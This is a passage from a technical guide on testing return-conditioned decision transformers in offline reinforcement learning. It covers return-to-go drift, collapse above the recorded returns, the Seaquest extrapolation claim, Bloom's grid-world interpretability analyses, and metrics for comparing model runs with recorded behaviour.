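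### Drift during an episode

A histogram of episode returns doesn't show every return-to-go in the training data, because the return-to-go falls during each episode. An expert Walker2d episode that scores 5,000 points has a return-to-go of about 3,500 at step 300. So even if no whole episode earned 3,500, that value is common in the data, but only after the first step.

The opposite problem arises when a target is ordinary at the start and becomes unusual later. Suppose recorded episodes worth 3,000 points earn 3 points per step, so they have 2,400 left at step 200. If a robot given the same target stumbles and earns only 1.5 points per step, it has 2,700 left at that step. The data may contain no robot moving that slowly with 2,700 points still to come. The next action then depends on how the network generalises, even though the data covered the starting target well. That action affects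 the next reward and therefore the next return-to-go, so a small mismatch can grow.

The tester can measure this drift from the step-by-step log. After rescaling each quantity by its standard deviation, the tester measures how far each step of a test episode is from the nearest recorded combination of state and return-to-go at about the same time step. The same distances for some recorded episodes kept out of the comparison set give the normal range. Drift may have caused a change in behaviour if the distance becomes abnormal before the change, but it is more likely a consequence if the distance becomes abnormal only afterwards.

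A stronger test uses the same mid-episode restart as the test for flat stretches, but resets the returns-to-go to values that recorded episodes had in similar states. If the robot recovers, the mismatch was probably the cause.

Chen and colleagues studied delayed rewards by changing the Hopper data and task so that the whole return arrives at the last step. This also prevents drift, because the return-to-go stays at its starting value until the end.

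| Hopper data | Ordinary rewards | All reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 |
| Medium-replay | 82.7 | 78.5 |
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 107.3 |

The ordinary version did at least as well, so drift can't have hurt it much at the one high target tested. A sweep of both versions would show whether this also holds at lower targets, where a model with ordinary rewards can use the falling number as a signal to slow down.

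### The low end

Requests for low returns can give erratic results even when the data contains many low-return episodes, as Hopper's medium-replay data does, because very different episodes can have the same low return. One robot falls at once, another starts fast and trips, and a third shuffles along until it loses its balance. A request for 200 points doesn't distinguish between these episodes, and a model trained with squared error tends to average their actions.

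The reward rules make low requested returns harder to match. Hopper and Walker2d give the robot about one point per step for staying upright, so a robot that merely stands for 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 points. To earn only 200, it usually has to fall at the right time.

With a frozen critic, Q-ALIGN DT fell early until the target return passed a threshold, when the falls stopped abruptly. The same falls occurred with a critic that kept learning, if its training target used returns-to-go that were barely raised. Yang and Zhang suggest a related explanation, that low-return behaviours are so varied, and so similar in value, that the critic gives weak and noisy guidance at low returns.

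They did not test this hypothesis separately, and it concerns a model trained with a critic. A plain decision transformer has no critic to introduce errors, but it still averages over different failures. Drift is an unlikely alternative explanation for the frozen-critic models, because the robots fell before much drift could build up.

The tester can check this explanation on another model by sorting the low-return recorded episodes by length and speed, then retraining with only one kind of failure in the data. If the low end of the curve becomes steadier, the mixture of failures probably caused the earlier instability.

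### Requests above the recorded returns

Nguyen and colleagues plotted achieved-return curves above histograms of the training returns for Walker2d. On the medium-replay data, the RvS network's curve rose until the target was near the best recorded return, then dropped quickly. It did not drop this way on the medium and medium-expert data. The decision transformer's curve stayed level for targets above the recorded returns on all three datasets.

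The HalfCheetah results show how large the drop can be. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target return for each dataset, while Nguyen and colleagues always set it to an expert's return. The last two RvS columns each add one of Nguyen and colleagues' two remedies.

| HalfCheetah data | RvS, tuned target | RvS, expert target | RvS with reweighting | RvS with regulariser | Decision transformer, expert target |
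|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 41.6 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 40.7 | 42.5 |
| Medium-replay | 38.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 36.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium-expert | 92.2 | 83.4 | 69.1 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

On medium-replay data, the network scored 38.0 with a target of 40, but only about as well as random actions with the expert target. A benchmark run at only one of these targets would have been very misleading.

Nguyen and colleagues blame both the data and the architecture. To address the data, they reweighted it so that training drew high-return episodes more often. This raised the score on Walker2d's medium-replay data from 54.0 to 61.2 but lowered every HalfCheetah score. A shortage of high-return episodes therefore can't be the whole explanation.

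The regulariser takes the best 5% of episodes, raises their returns-to-go until each total is at least the best return in the dataset, and trains the network to predict the same recorded actions. The network learns to respond to any very high request by imitating the best episodes. This prevents the collapse, but a flat curve for requests above the best return in the dataset is then a result of the training rule, not a sign that the network generalised well on its own.

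Nguyen and colleagues think the decision transformer's achieved return stays level because attention lets the model ignore an unfamiliar return-to-go. They tested this by combining each return-to-go with its state in a single input item, so that the model could no longer ignore it. Averaged over ten seeds, this version's achieved returns followed the request closely within the range of the data and fell quickly above it.

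The result also fits another explanation. In Chen and colleagues' design, the return-to-go R enters the locomotion models as a vector wR + b, which the network then rescales to a standard size. When R is large, b hardly matters, so further increases barely change the rescaled vector. If w and b are equally long and at right angles, raising R from 0 to 5 turns the vector by 79 degrees, but raising it from 5 to 10 turns it by less than 6 more. The original model may therefore level off because very high requests give it nearly identical inputs. In the joined version, a large return-to-go could leave the state with little influence on the rescaled vector. Measuring how that vector changes as the return-to-go increases would test this explanation.

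Nguyen and colleagues call a model reliable if its return doesn't fall when the target exceeds the returns in the data, so even a model that ignores its target qualifies. The joined version responds better to targets within the data's range but fails on targets outside it. RADT may have the same weakness, which would fit its large error on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data in the sweep by Yang and Zhang.

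However, a responsive model may not have to collapse. Sawala's bachelor's thesis, *Low-Latency Language-Action Foundation Models via Upside-Down RL*, reports closer tracking than the decision transformer achieves, even for commands outside the data. One of its models processes the state first and then adds the command. The command also includes the number of steps remaining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

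Capping the target at the best recorded return is a simple precaution, but it doesn't always give the highest score. For RvS on Walker2d's medium data, Nguyen and colleagues got better results at 0.8 times the best recorded return. A sweep should therefore include several targets just below the top of the data, where the achieved return can already be declining.

### The Seaquest result

In 2021 Chen and colleagues reported that the decision transformer could exceed the best episode in its data on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, when asked for more than that episode had earned. They concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate. Nguyen and colleagues later reported that RvS with both remedies achieved returns far above the best recorded episode in Seaquest and Qbert.

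The raw scores make both claims doubtful. The first column below is calculated from Chen and colleagues' targets, which they describe as about five times the best return in the dataset. The RvS scores are converted from normalised values.

| Game | Best recorded return | Behaviour cloning | Decision transformer | RvS | RvS with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | about 290 | 969 | 1,129 | 152 | 656 |
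| Qbert | about 500 | 2,464 | 2,216 | 111 | 2,703 |

The behaviour-cloning model has no return input, yet it scored more than three times the supposed maximum in Seaquest and almost five times in Qbert. An imitator of mixed-quality play is very unlikely to beat its best example by that much. More likely, the recorded returns and the scores use different units. Atari researchers commonly clip rewards during training, so every gain counts as 1 however many points the game awards. If the dataset holds clipped rewards and the evaluation counts game points, the comparison doesn't show extrapolation. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the units match.

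Even if they do match, the request explains little of the excess. The decision transformer scored 161 points more than the clone in Seaquest, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors with three seeds each. To settle this, a tester would have to recompute every recorded return in game points, repeat the sweep with more seeds and include the clone.

Yang and Zhang's 2026 sweeps also requested returns above the recorded ones, but on locomotion robots. On HalfCheetah, the plain decision transformer's error was close to that of a flat line, so the sweeps provide no evidence that it extrapolates there.

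Joseph Bloom, who studied the internals of small decision transformers, has suggested that some extrapolation may be a coincidence. Many functions from return to behaviour fit the training data about equally well, and in certain games some of them happen to keep working beyond it. He had trained a model that seemed to do this, but said he would be more interested in qualitatively different behaviour at requests outside the data. If he is right, models that differ only in their training seed should often disagree when the requested return is above the training data, while agreeing when it is within the data. Agreement among seeds above the data would be weaker evidence against him, because networks of the same design may happen to extrapolate in the same way.

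### Working out what a jump or dip is

1. **Repeat the suspicious targets with new episodes and new seeds.** A sweep with 125 targets has 124 neighbouring pairs, and about six of them will differ by more than two standard errors through noise alone. With a spread of 20 and 30 episodes per target, a jump has to exceed roughly 18 points before it stands out from all 124. In fresh episodes at just the two chosen targets, a difference of about 10 points is enough.
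2. **Refine the grid.** Run the target halfway between the two, then keep halving the interval that contains the change. Five halvings narrow a 10-point interval to about 0.3. A true switch stays abrupt, while a steep but continuous rise, such as the S-shaped grid-world curve in the next section, spreads out.
3. **Compare the change with the histogram of recorded returns.** Check whether it lies in a gap, in a well-covered region or above the best return recorded from the start states used in the sweep.
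4. **Plot every episode.** Use colour for the seed and a different symbol for episodes that ended early. If the dots form separate bands, inspect a few episodes from each.
5. **Classify the feature and run the test that could prove the classification wrong.** The table gives the usual signs.

| Feature | Single episodes | Position on the histogram | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Same mixture on both sides of the jump | Anywhere | Run new episodes at both targets |
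| Two behaviours averaged together | Two bands whose shares change with the target | Often around a gap | Rerun each start state on a fine grid |
| Gap in the data | Scores at the recorded clusters, or stumbles between them | Between clusters | Add episodes in the gap and retrain |
| Drift | Normal at first, then a change of pace or a fall | Often in a well-covered region | Reset the return-to-go in mid-episode |
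| Mixed failures | Several kinds of slow or short episode | Low end | Retrain with one kind of failure |
| Collapse above the data | Failures at most high targets | Above the best recorded return | Train the response to high requests and sweep again |

In an environment with randomness, the tester should compare a dip with the expected curve before using this table, because lucky outcomes of the kind Paster and colleagues studied can bend even a perfectly trained model's curve. If a feature appears with only one seed, the sweep report should attribute it to that model, not to the method or the data.

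## Recording what the model does at each target

Two episodes can have the same return even if the agent completes its task in only one of them. In Pei and colleagues' maze task, the reward grows as the agent gets closer to the goal, so an agent that never arrives still earns something. Suppose the reward per step is exp(−d), where d is the distance to the goal, and an episode lasts 300 steps. An agent that waits at a distance of 0.69 earns about half a point per step, or about 150 in total. An agent that spends 150 steps far enough away to earn almost nothing and the next 150 on the goal also earns about 150, but only this second agent solves the maze.

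Pei and colleagues drew sample paths for their model at three targets, and higher targets gave more direct paths to the goal. They offer the drawing as an illustration, not a substitute for the curves. A few paths can show what a behaviour looks like, but to measure how often it occurs, the tester needs behaviour descriptors, which are measured features of an episode other than its return.

### Choosing and logging descriptors

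The tester should write down the descriptors before looking at any results. If 20 independent descriptors have nothing to do with the target, testing each at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. The tester can later add a descriptor suggested by watching episodes, but should measure it on fresh ones.

The log already records one descriptor, how each episode ended. Other useful candidates include:

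- the separate parts of the reward, such as speed and effort
- which way the agent went wherever the task offers a choice
- when things happened, such as the speed in the first and last 200 steps.

A descriptor is most informative when it can change while the return stays the same. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so its average speed is close to its return per step, and a plot of speed against target will look much like the achieved-return curve. Stride length, stride frequency and body angle would be more informative, because different gaits can reach the same speed.

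Each descriptor needs one value per episode in the log, and its own plot against the target. For an event that happens in a share p of n episodes, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near p = 0.5, this is 5 percentage points with 100 episodes and 2.2 with 500.

When a descriptor changes between neighbouring targets, the tester should watch episodes from both targets, even if the achieved return stayed level. The most informative pairs share a start state and all random seeds. These episodes are identical until the model first chooses a different action, so the tester can find the exact step at which the target changed the model's choice. Picking pairs at random and hiding the target from the person watching helps keep the tester from looking for episodes that fit their expectations.

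### A grid world with moving obstacles

Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, combined a return sweep with a record of the model's behaviour and an analysis of the network's internals. His task, Dynamic Obstacles, comes from Minigrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it sees only part of the grid. It must reach a fixed goal square while obstacles move at random on every step. Walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with a return of −1. Reaching the goal earns a positive return that shrinks the longer the agent takes, and running out of time earns 0.

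For training data, Bloom saved the episodes that another agent produced while it learned the task by trial and error. This was quicker than building agents of different skill, and it gave him failures as well as successes. He trained decision transformers with up to two layers and up to nine time steps of context. The model that performed well most reliably had one layer and one time step of context. Its input was the current state and return-to-go, with no history, so it could not use recent actions to identify a recorded policy and follow that instead of the requested return.

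Bloom ran 500 episodes at each target. The documentation of his code, *src.decision_transformer package*, lists a default sweep of 21 targets from −1 to 1 with 100 episodes each. The resulting curve was S-shaped, well away from the diagonal in places, but he considered the model good enough to analyse for three reasons:

- The curve met the diagonal at the targets that mattered most. The agent reliably failed at −1, usually survived until time ran out at 0, and reliably reached the goal near 1.
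- Returns between −1 and 0 never occur in the training data, so targets in that range are no test of the model.
- An exact positive return requires reaching the goal after an exact number of steps, which is hard when obstacles move at random. The data also contained few episodes with low positive returns.

The second reason is stronger than Bloom suggests. No single episode can earn −0.5 under the task's rules, so a model can average −0.5 only by mixing outcomes, such as by crashing in half of its episodes and running out of time in the rest. In this stretch, the curve mostly measures how often each outcome occurs, which a plot of the shares of collisions, time-outs and successes would show directly.

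One commenter disputed the third reason, arguing that although random obstacles may prevent the agent from finishing after exactly 14 steps, it could still finish after 10 to 18 and get the right return on average. Bloom replied that this might hold with unlimited training data. He said that with few examples of low positive returns, finishing at the wrong time adds little to the training loss compared with failing when asked to succeed, so the network may devote little of its capacity to timing. He also mentioned that the model achieved closer to 0.8 when asked for about 0.3.

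That point might stay off the diagonal even with unlimited data. Some recorded episodes with a return of 0.3 may have come from a skilled agent delayed by obstacles. A perfectly trained model would copy the skilled actions but usually face fewer delays, so it would finish sooner and score above 0.3. Luck has the same effect here as in the earlier gamble, except that bad luck in the data raises the achieved return. Counting the steps that recorded episodes lost to blocked paths would show whether this effect matters in this task.

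The table gives Bloom's summary of the model's behaviour. He used 0.90 as the high target because no episode can earn a full 1 when the reward shrinks with time.

| Does the model avoid... | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walls? | yes | yes | yes |
| obstacles? | no | yes | yes |
| the goal? | yes | yes | no |

When the requested return is −1, the model fails by walking into obstacles but not into walls, although both end the episode with the same return. An achieved-return curve cannot show which kind of failure occurred, so an auditor who saw only the curve might reasonably assume that requesting failure produces every kind.

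Bloom traces the preference to how he encoded the grid. He gave the network plain numbers for the type and colour of each object, so the type value for an obstacle (6) was three quarters of the value for a goal (8). The table uses the weights he found for the square directly ahead, 0.27 for type and −0.742 for colour. The last column shows the resulting push towards moving forward instead of turning right.

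| Square ahead | Type | Colour | Push towards moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This push comes from the state alone, before the network combines it with the return-to-go, so it discourages walking into walls at every target. It does almost nothing to discourage walking into obstacles. Bloom calls the table a back-of-the-envelope calculation, since other squares also affect the choice.

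The training data could also explain the preference for obstacles. Walls don't move, so the agent that produced the data may have learned to avoid them early, leaving few recorded collisions with walls. Counting how many of the −1 episodes ended at a wall would test this. In a later comment, Bloom said results with a better encoding were mostly similar. If the preference for obstacles was among the results that stayed similar, the encoding can't be the main cause.

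The behaviour table covers only three targets, so it also leaves the switching points uncertain. According to the table, the model avoids obstacles at a target of 0, but elsewhere Bloom says that it does so at targets above about 0.2 to 0.3, which may apply only to certain positions on the grid. Plotting the collision rate at all 21 targets would show where the behaviour changes. The example training command in the project's README tests the model only at −1, 0 and 1, where the final model's curve met the diagonal, so that routine check could not have revealed the S shape.

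### From behaviour to parts of the network

Bloom then looked for the parts of the network that produce each behaviour. His model's attention layer has two parallel heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small block that processes each item separately, follows them. Information about the requested return can reach the state's item, and so affect the action, only through the heads. Because Bloom had removed the usual normalisation steps, he could split each action's score into a sum of contributions from the network's parts.

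He also removed one part at a time by replacing its output with its average. Using zero instead gave similar results. His examples are in the table.

| Part removed | Target | Situation | Probability of moving forward before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Next to the goal, coming from the top | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | 0.90 | Facing an obstacle | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | −1 | Next to the goal, coming from the left | about 0 | 0.88 |

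Without head 0, the model enters the goal when the user asked it to fail, and without head 1 it walks into an obstacle when the user asked for success. Avoiding the goal depends on a different part of the network for each direction of approach, although it looked like one behaviour in the earlier table. A tester who checked only one direction could therefore miss a fault in the other.

Bloom worked out in more detail how head 1 prevents collisions. The return-to-go pushes the model towards moving forward. When the square ahead is empty, head 1 can pass that push on to the state's item. When the square is occupied, the head shifts its attention from the return-to-go to the state, and a high type number ahead then lowers the score for moving forward. The MLP strengthens this effect. Although the goal has the highest type number, the model presumably enters it at high targets because the direct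 push of 1.42 outweighs the head's contribution.

Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. He chose the training settings partly to make the network easy to interpret, and a model with one layer, no history and three actions gives only weak evidence that the same methods would work on larger ones. He was surprised by how neatly the behaviours separated and saw no strong reason to expect the same in bigger models. A tester can produce the behaviour table for a network of any size, whether or not these findings hold for larger models.

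### A task that needs memory

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023), Bloom studied a three-layer model called MemoryDT on a memory task. The agent starts beside a ball or a key, walks down a corridor, and must turn towards the matching object at the end. The correct turn gives a positive return, and a wrong turn or running out of time gives 0. Bloom trained the model on 24,000 episodes from an agent that had learned the task. In two thirds of them, he made the agent's choices much more random so the data would include failures and recoveries.

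The model distinguished success from failure but had not learned how the return depends on the time taken. At a target of 0.90 it walked to the matching object, and at 0 it walked to the wrong one. Wandering until time ran out would also have earned 0, so only a descriptor shows which failure occurred. The two routes differ only after the turn at the end of the corridor, so a descriptor such as the average position on the grid would mix that one decision with many steps that are the same at both targets.

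The task has four layouts, because the starting object and the positions of the two end objects can each vary in two ways. One layout was an exception, in which MemoryDT did not clearly favour either turn at a target of about 0.9. When Bloom followed the model's most probable actions, it turned right twice, which brought the starting object back into view, then turned right again and went to the correct object. At a target of 0 in the same layout, it turned towards the wrong object with a probability of 88%. The network could evidently use the information about which object was wrong, even though it did not clearly favour the turn towards the correct one at the higher target.

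If all layouts are equally common, this look back appears in at most a quarter of high-target episodes. An average over layouts could make it seem like an occasional random error, so the tester should plot each descriptor separately for each layout.

The model was also more erratic at a target of 0, especially away from its usual route. It spread its probability over many more actions, including useless ones such as dropping an object. A tester can measure this with the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. Most of the training episodes came from the agent that chose its actions very randomly, and low returns were probably more common in those episodes. A request for 0 may therefore lead the model to imitate that agent's randomness as well as its failures.

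Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found a direction in the network's internal representation that indicates whether the starting object is a ball or a key. Reversing the signal along this direction should reverse the model's preferred turn, and it often did, both at a target of 0 and at 0.892, the return of the best possible policy. It failed at 0.892 for one arrangement of the end objects. The model therefore follows the matching rule only approximately, and its behaviour at 0 is not always the opposite of its behaviour at 0.892.

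### A speed that rises with the target

The grid-world models choose among a few distinct outcomes, but a running robot can vary its speed continuously. Yang and Zhang trained Q-ALIGN DT with a penalty for ordering requests wrongly and measured its forward speed on HalfCheetah. The robot ran faster at higher targets for every training dataset they plotted, and they found the same trend on Ant's medium data.

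Because HalfCheetah's reward is mostly speed, this result largely follows from the model's achieved returns being close to the requested ones. But a robot could reach a medium average speed by running at that speed throughout, by alternating between slow and fast running within an episode, or by running slowly in some episodes and fast in others.

The last possibility is unlikely on the medium-expert data because the tracking error there is small. As calculated earlier, that error implies a typical spread of less than about 7 points between episodes at the same target. The two recorded gaits score about 43 and 88 on the D4RL scale, so a model that picked one at random in each episode would have a spread of up to about 22 points.

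Yang and Zhang also plotted the speed at each time step for several targets, using the same kind of data. They conclude that the robot adapts its gait and speed to the target instead of following a single policy. These plots show more detail than an average per episode, but each line is an average over 30 runs, so it could rise smoothly even if individual runs switched abruptly from slow to fast at different times. Plots of single runs would show whether this happened. The claim about gait would also need evidence on the robot's strides, since speed alone doesn't determine how its legs move.

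The same plot shows that the model can postpone some of the requested reward until late in the episode. This caused trouble when Yang and Zhang transferred the model to a version of the target-speed task with speeds from 0 to 3 and episodes of only 200 steps. They tried 40 target returns for the lowest speed and 40 for the highest, kept the best one for each, and interpolated linearly between them for the other speeds. The average episode return was −142.3, compared with −764.6 for the plain decision transformer.

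They infer a smooth, nearly linear link between the request and the speed from the success of the straight line, but the scores support this less firmly than they suggest. If the target speeds are evenly spread, a robot that always ran at 1.5 would lose 0.75 per step, or 150 per episode, before the penalty for effort. Q-ALIGN DT did only slightly better, although its score includes that penalty and the time it needed to reach the right speed. The decision transformer lost 3.8 per step. With targets averaging 1.5, this suggests it ran at about 5, the speed of the medium policy, whatever the request. A plot of actual against target speed would be much more informative than either score.

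### Telling switches from continuous adjustment

A curve can rise because the model switches between a few behaviours or because it adjusts one behaviour continuously. *Decision Transformer Pocket*, a small self-published demonstration without independent review, shows the simplest kind of switch. An agent in a corridor can take a nearby reward of 0.4, or fetch a key, open a door and collect treasure worth 1.0. The decision transformer took the nearby reward in all 300 episodes when the target was 0.4 and the treasure in all 300 when it was 1.0.

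The behaviour-cloning control achieved the requested outcome in 33.3% of episodes at one target and 66.7% at the other. There were three starting positions, so it probably took the nearby reward from one and the treasure from the other two. If the environment and both models are deterministic, the 300 episodes per target amount to three distinct episodes. The control is also much smaller, with 595 parameters against 18,371. The demonstration shows that changing the requested return can change the outcome, but two targets are too few to locate the return at which the outcome changes.

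For a measured descriptor such as speed, the spread at a single target helps to separate the two cases. If a model shows value d₁ in a share 1 − p of its episodes and d₂ in the rest, the variance across episodes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = p(1-p)(d_2 - d_1)^2 + v$$

where v is the ordinary variance within each behaviour, taken to be the same for both. With speeds of 5 and 11 in equal shares, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 3. This extra spread is largest in the middle of the change and disappears once one behaviour has taken over. A model that adjusts its speed continuously doesn't produce such a peak.

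A model can also switch behavior in the middle of an episode, so the test needs a second step. The tester should check how the descriptor changes over time within single runs, then add a target halfway between two existing ones.

| Pattern | Across episodes at one target | Within one episode | At a new target halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between episodes | Two or more clusters | Steady at one of a few values | The same values in different shares |
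| Switching within episodes | One cluster if the timing is consistent | Moves between a few values | The same values for different lengths of time |
| Continuous adjustment | One cluster that moves with the target | Steady, or varying smoothly | A new value in between |

Events such as collisions need a different test, because each episode either contains one or doesn't. Like an average return, a collision rate can rise smoothly even if every start state has a sharp switch. It can also rise steeply when the model's choices change only a little. If the agent meets an obstacle ten times in an episode and walks into it with probability q each time, the share of episodes that end in a collision is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 10% for q = 0.01, 40% for q = 0.05 and 89% for q = 0.2.

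The tester can avoid this by fixing the state and changing only the request. Bloom's software includes an app in which a person plays the game while watching the model's action probabilities, so the tester can examine states the model would rarely reach on its own. The tester could save a few dozen states where the choice of action matters, such as those where the agent faces an obstacle or the goal, and record the action probabilities in each state at every target. A sudden jump in the probabilities at one target means the model switches there, while a gradual change means it mixes its actions in proportions that depend on the request.

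Bloom and Bailey mention unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT detects separate ranges of requested return. If this holds up, all targets within one range should give much the same action probabilities, and a sweep over fixed states would show those probabilities changing in steps between ranges.

The number of episodes the tester has to watch depends on how behaviour changes with the target. If it changes continuously, episodes from a few evenly spaced targets give a fair idea of what happens between them. If it switches from one behaviour to another, the tester needs episodes of each behaviour and more closely spaced targets around each switch.

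## Which behaviours were kept from mixed-quality data

When an achieved-return curve follows the diagonal, it is tempting to conclude that the model has kept everything in its data, from the worst play to the best. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- a level claim: the model can reach a given return
- a manner claim: it reaches that return in the way the recorded episodes did
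- a variety claim: it can reproduce each of the distinct ways in which recorded episodes reached that return.

The curve shows only which returns the model can reach on request, not whether it kept all the behaviours in the data that lead to each return. Bloom's grid-world model reached a return of −1 on request, but always by hitting obstacles and never walls. If his data contained both kinds of failure, it would be wrong to claim that the model kept the full variety.

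### Comparing runs with recorded episodes

To test manner and variety, the tester needs recorded episodes to compare the model's runs with.

1. Sort the recorded episodes by return, divide them into bands, and hold out a few episodes from each band before training. If the model is already trained, use its training episodes, but a close match may then mean that it memorised them.
2. For each held-out episode, request its return from the same start state.
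3. Collect the states, actions and behaviour descriptors from the runs and from the recorded episodes.
4. For each quantity, measure the distance between its distribution in the runs and in the recorded band.
5. Repeat the comparison with recorded episodes whose return matches the achieved return instead of the target.

The last step distinguishes getting the wrong return from behaving differently from the training episodes. If a model earns 2,000 points when asked for 3,000, its runs will look different from the 3,000-point episodes even if they faithfully copy the 2,000-point ones.

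A suitable distance is Wasserstein-1, the smallest average amount by which the values in one set must move to turn it into the other. For one quantity with n values in each set, the tester sorts both sets and averages the differences:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right|$$

Suppose half the recorded episodes in a band ran at a speed of 2 and half at 4, while the model always runs at 3. The average speeds are equal, but the distance between the two speed distributions is 1.

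The distance is above zero even for two samples of the same behaviour, so it needs reference points. The distance between two random halves of the recorded band shows how much is due to sampling alone. The distance from the behaviour-cloning control's runs to the band shows how close a model gets without being given the target. All three distances should be computed from the same number of episodes.

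To test a claim about variety, the tester groups the recorded episodes in a return band by a descriptor such as route, then counts how many of the model's runs fall into each group. If the model reproduces the band's proportions, the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a variant that makes up 5% of the band.

### Matching whole distributions

Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, measured this kind of match. They treat the return as one of many ways to summarise an episode's future. Their Categorical Decision Transformer receives a 31-bin histogram of the remaining rewards instead of their sum, so a user can also request that rewards come steadily or in bursts. Both models can use another feature, such as forward speed, in place of reward.

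The researchers sorted the episodes in D4RL's medium-expert datasets by return, held out the five best and five from the middle, and trained on the rest. They then gave each model the summary of a held-out episode as its target. For each of four training seeds, they used 20 runs to measure the Wasserstein-1 distance between the feature's distribution in that episode and in the model's runs. The table shows the results for Walker2d with the middle episodes as targets.

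| | Average return | Distance from the recorded reward distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out episodes | 3,801 | 0 |
| Decision transformer | 4,055 | 0.63 |
| Categorical Decision Transformer | 3,265 | 0.11 |

The decision transformer came closer than the categorical model to the right return, but its distribution of rewards was more than five times as far from the right one. Its returns had a spread of 849 points, which would fit a mixture of medium and expert runs. Across all six combinations of robot and target quality, the decision transformer was closer in return in five, and the categorical model was closer in reward distribution in four.

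The categorical model's low return shows a weakness of the measure. Two distributions can't have averages further apart than their Wasserstein-1 distance, so this model earned nearly the recorded reward per step. If the held-out episodes lasted the full 1,000 steps, the model's episodes probably ended before about step 900 on average. Histograms scaled to a total of 1 don't show episode length, so the tester has to compare length separately. They also don't show the order of events, so an episode that starts slowly and ends fast has the same speed histogram as one that does the reverse.

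The binned formula in the paper's appendix also appears to contain a mistake. It uses the difference between two bins' weights where it should use the distance between their values. The general definition above it is correct.

Furuta and colleagues combined 500 episodes of HalfCheetah running forward with 500 of it backflipping, and used vertical velocity as the feature. The decision transformer received the sum of vertical velocities, which is the same for both behaviours. It leaned towards backflips and matched neither behaviour well. Its average distance from single-behaviour targets was 2.68, compared with 1.56 for the categorical model.

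The choice of feature probably explains much of this. Vertical velocity summed over an episode is proportional to the net change in height, which is close to zero for both running and backflipping, so the target hardly indicated which one to perform. A target return has the same limitation whenever two recorded behaviours earn the same return. The achieved return can then match the requested return exactly even if the model reproduces only one of the two behaviours.

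A model can also lose a behaviour that the target does distinguish. On Ant's medium-expert data, the decision transformer received the summed velocities in two directions and always produced the medium behaviour, even when its target was an expert episode. Its distance from the target was 1.71 for expert episodes and 0.26 for medium ones. The categorical model, trained on the same data, reduced the expert distance to 0.80. The decision transformer itself therefore caused the plateau, because the data contained more expert behaviour than it could reproduce.

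Furuta and colleagues found a similar result on a dataset with 31 target speeds from 0 to 3, where they kept 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 out of training and then requested them. The decision transformer's distances were 1.20, 0.53 and 0.86, while the categorical model's were between 0.06 and 0.21. A model that ignored the target and spread its speed evenly from 0 to 3 would score about 1.08, 0.75 and 1.08 against runs at exactly those speeds, so the decision transformer was hardly following the request.

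### Does a request amount to imitating a slice of the data?

In 2021, Chen and colleagues asked whether a decision transformer merely imitates the part of its data that has the requested return. They tested this with percentile behaviour cloning, the control from the section on designing the sweep, using slices of several sizes. The table lists scores for the larger slices alongside the top-10% scores.

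| Task | Decision transformer | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 82.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.6 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Averaged over eight medium and medium-replay datasets, the decision transformer scored 56.1 and a policy cloned from the best 10% of the data scored 56.7. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model can focus on one part of the data after training on all of it. They noted that finding the best subset to clone requires testing several in the environment, so they offered the clones as a diagnostic, not a practical method.

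On Hopper, the clone got worse as poorer episodes were added to its training data. In Breakout and Pong, it got better, because the best 10% of that data is only 50,000 steps. The large gap in Breakout therefore shows that a network needs more than 50,000 steps to play well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision transformer learned general skills from episodes unlike the ones requested. A clone trained on all the data and then fine-tuned on the best 10% would be a fairer control, since it would have the same chance to learn those skills.

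Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, retested the decision transformer against a small network that cloned the best 10% of episodes, with each episode's whole reward moved to its last step. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the clone scored 93.5 and the decision transformer 71.6, over five seeds. This reversed the 2021 result with delayed reward, when the clone scored 70.6 and the decision transformer 78.5. The clone also scored higher on six of the other eight datasets, though its overall average was only slightly higher (78.2 against 75.4).

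Omori and colleagues explain why conditioning on return and filtering episodes should behave alike when reward comes only at the end. If the return records only whether an episode succeeded, adding it to the input identifies the good episodes, as does filtering. The formula for a faultless model supports this explanation for a task with a single decision, where requesting return g produces exactly the actions in the episodes that earned g.

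They also trained a decision transformer on only the best 10% of episodes. It averaged 72.9, slightly less than the model trained on all the data, and they take this as a sign that the model learns from poor episodes too. The evidence is thin, because more than two thirds of the difference comes from HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, where the filtered model's scores had a spread of 20 points. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the filtered model scored 11 points higher than the model trained on everything.

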